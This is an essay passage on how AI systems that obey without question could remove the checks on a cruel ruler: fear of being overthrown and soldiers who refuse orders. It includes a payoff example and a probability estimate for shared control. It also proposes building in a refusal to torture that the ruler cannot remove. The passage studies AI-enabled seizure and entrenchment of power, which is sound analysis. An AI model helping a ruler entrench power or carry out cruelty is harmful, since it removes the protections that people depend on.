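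A ruler who tortures only out of fear would be less cruel if nobody could overthrow him, but a sadist could be more cruel. Suppose that torturing a suspected plotter gives an insecure ruler 3 units of benefit in added safety but makes enemies who do him 2 units of harm. He does it even if he takes no pleasure in it. Torturing a harmless prisoner does him the same harm and adds no safety, so an insecure sadist who gets 1 unit of pleasure from it holds back. If nobody could overthrow either ruler, safety and new enemies would no longer matter. The frightened ruler would then have no reason to torture anyone, and the sadist would have no reason to spare the harmless prisoner.

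A sadist who can be overthrown also needs other people to carry out his orders, and they may refuse, as Ceaușescu's soldiers eventually did. Obedient machines would remove that limit too. The ruler's conscience might still restrain him, but not if he enjoys cruelty.

The AI could restrain the ruler if its makers had designed it to protect his position but refuse to torture or kill for him. He would then have no need to fear being overthrown, but his power would still have limits. The makers would have to build in this refusal before he took control and make it impossible for him to remove, because a ruler who wanted to torture people would have good reason to try.

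The optimist thinks a small group in control would be safer than one person. Suppose three people share control, any order needs two of them to agree, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being a sadist. The chance that at least two are sadists is only about 0.7 per cent. But real allies would have chosen one another, so their chances wouldn't be independent and the risk would probably be higher. Each would also have two rivals again, and therefore a reason to strike first, unless the AI protected all three from one another.
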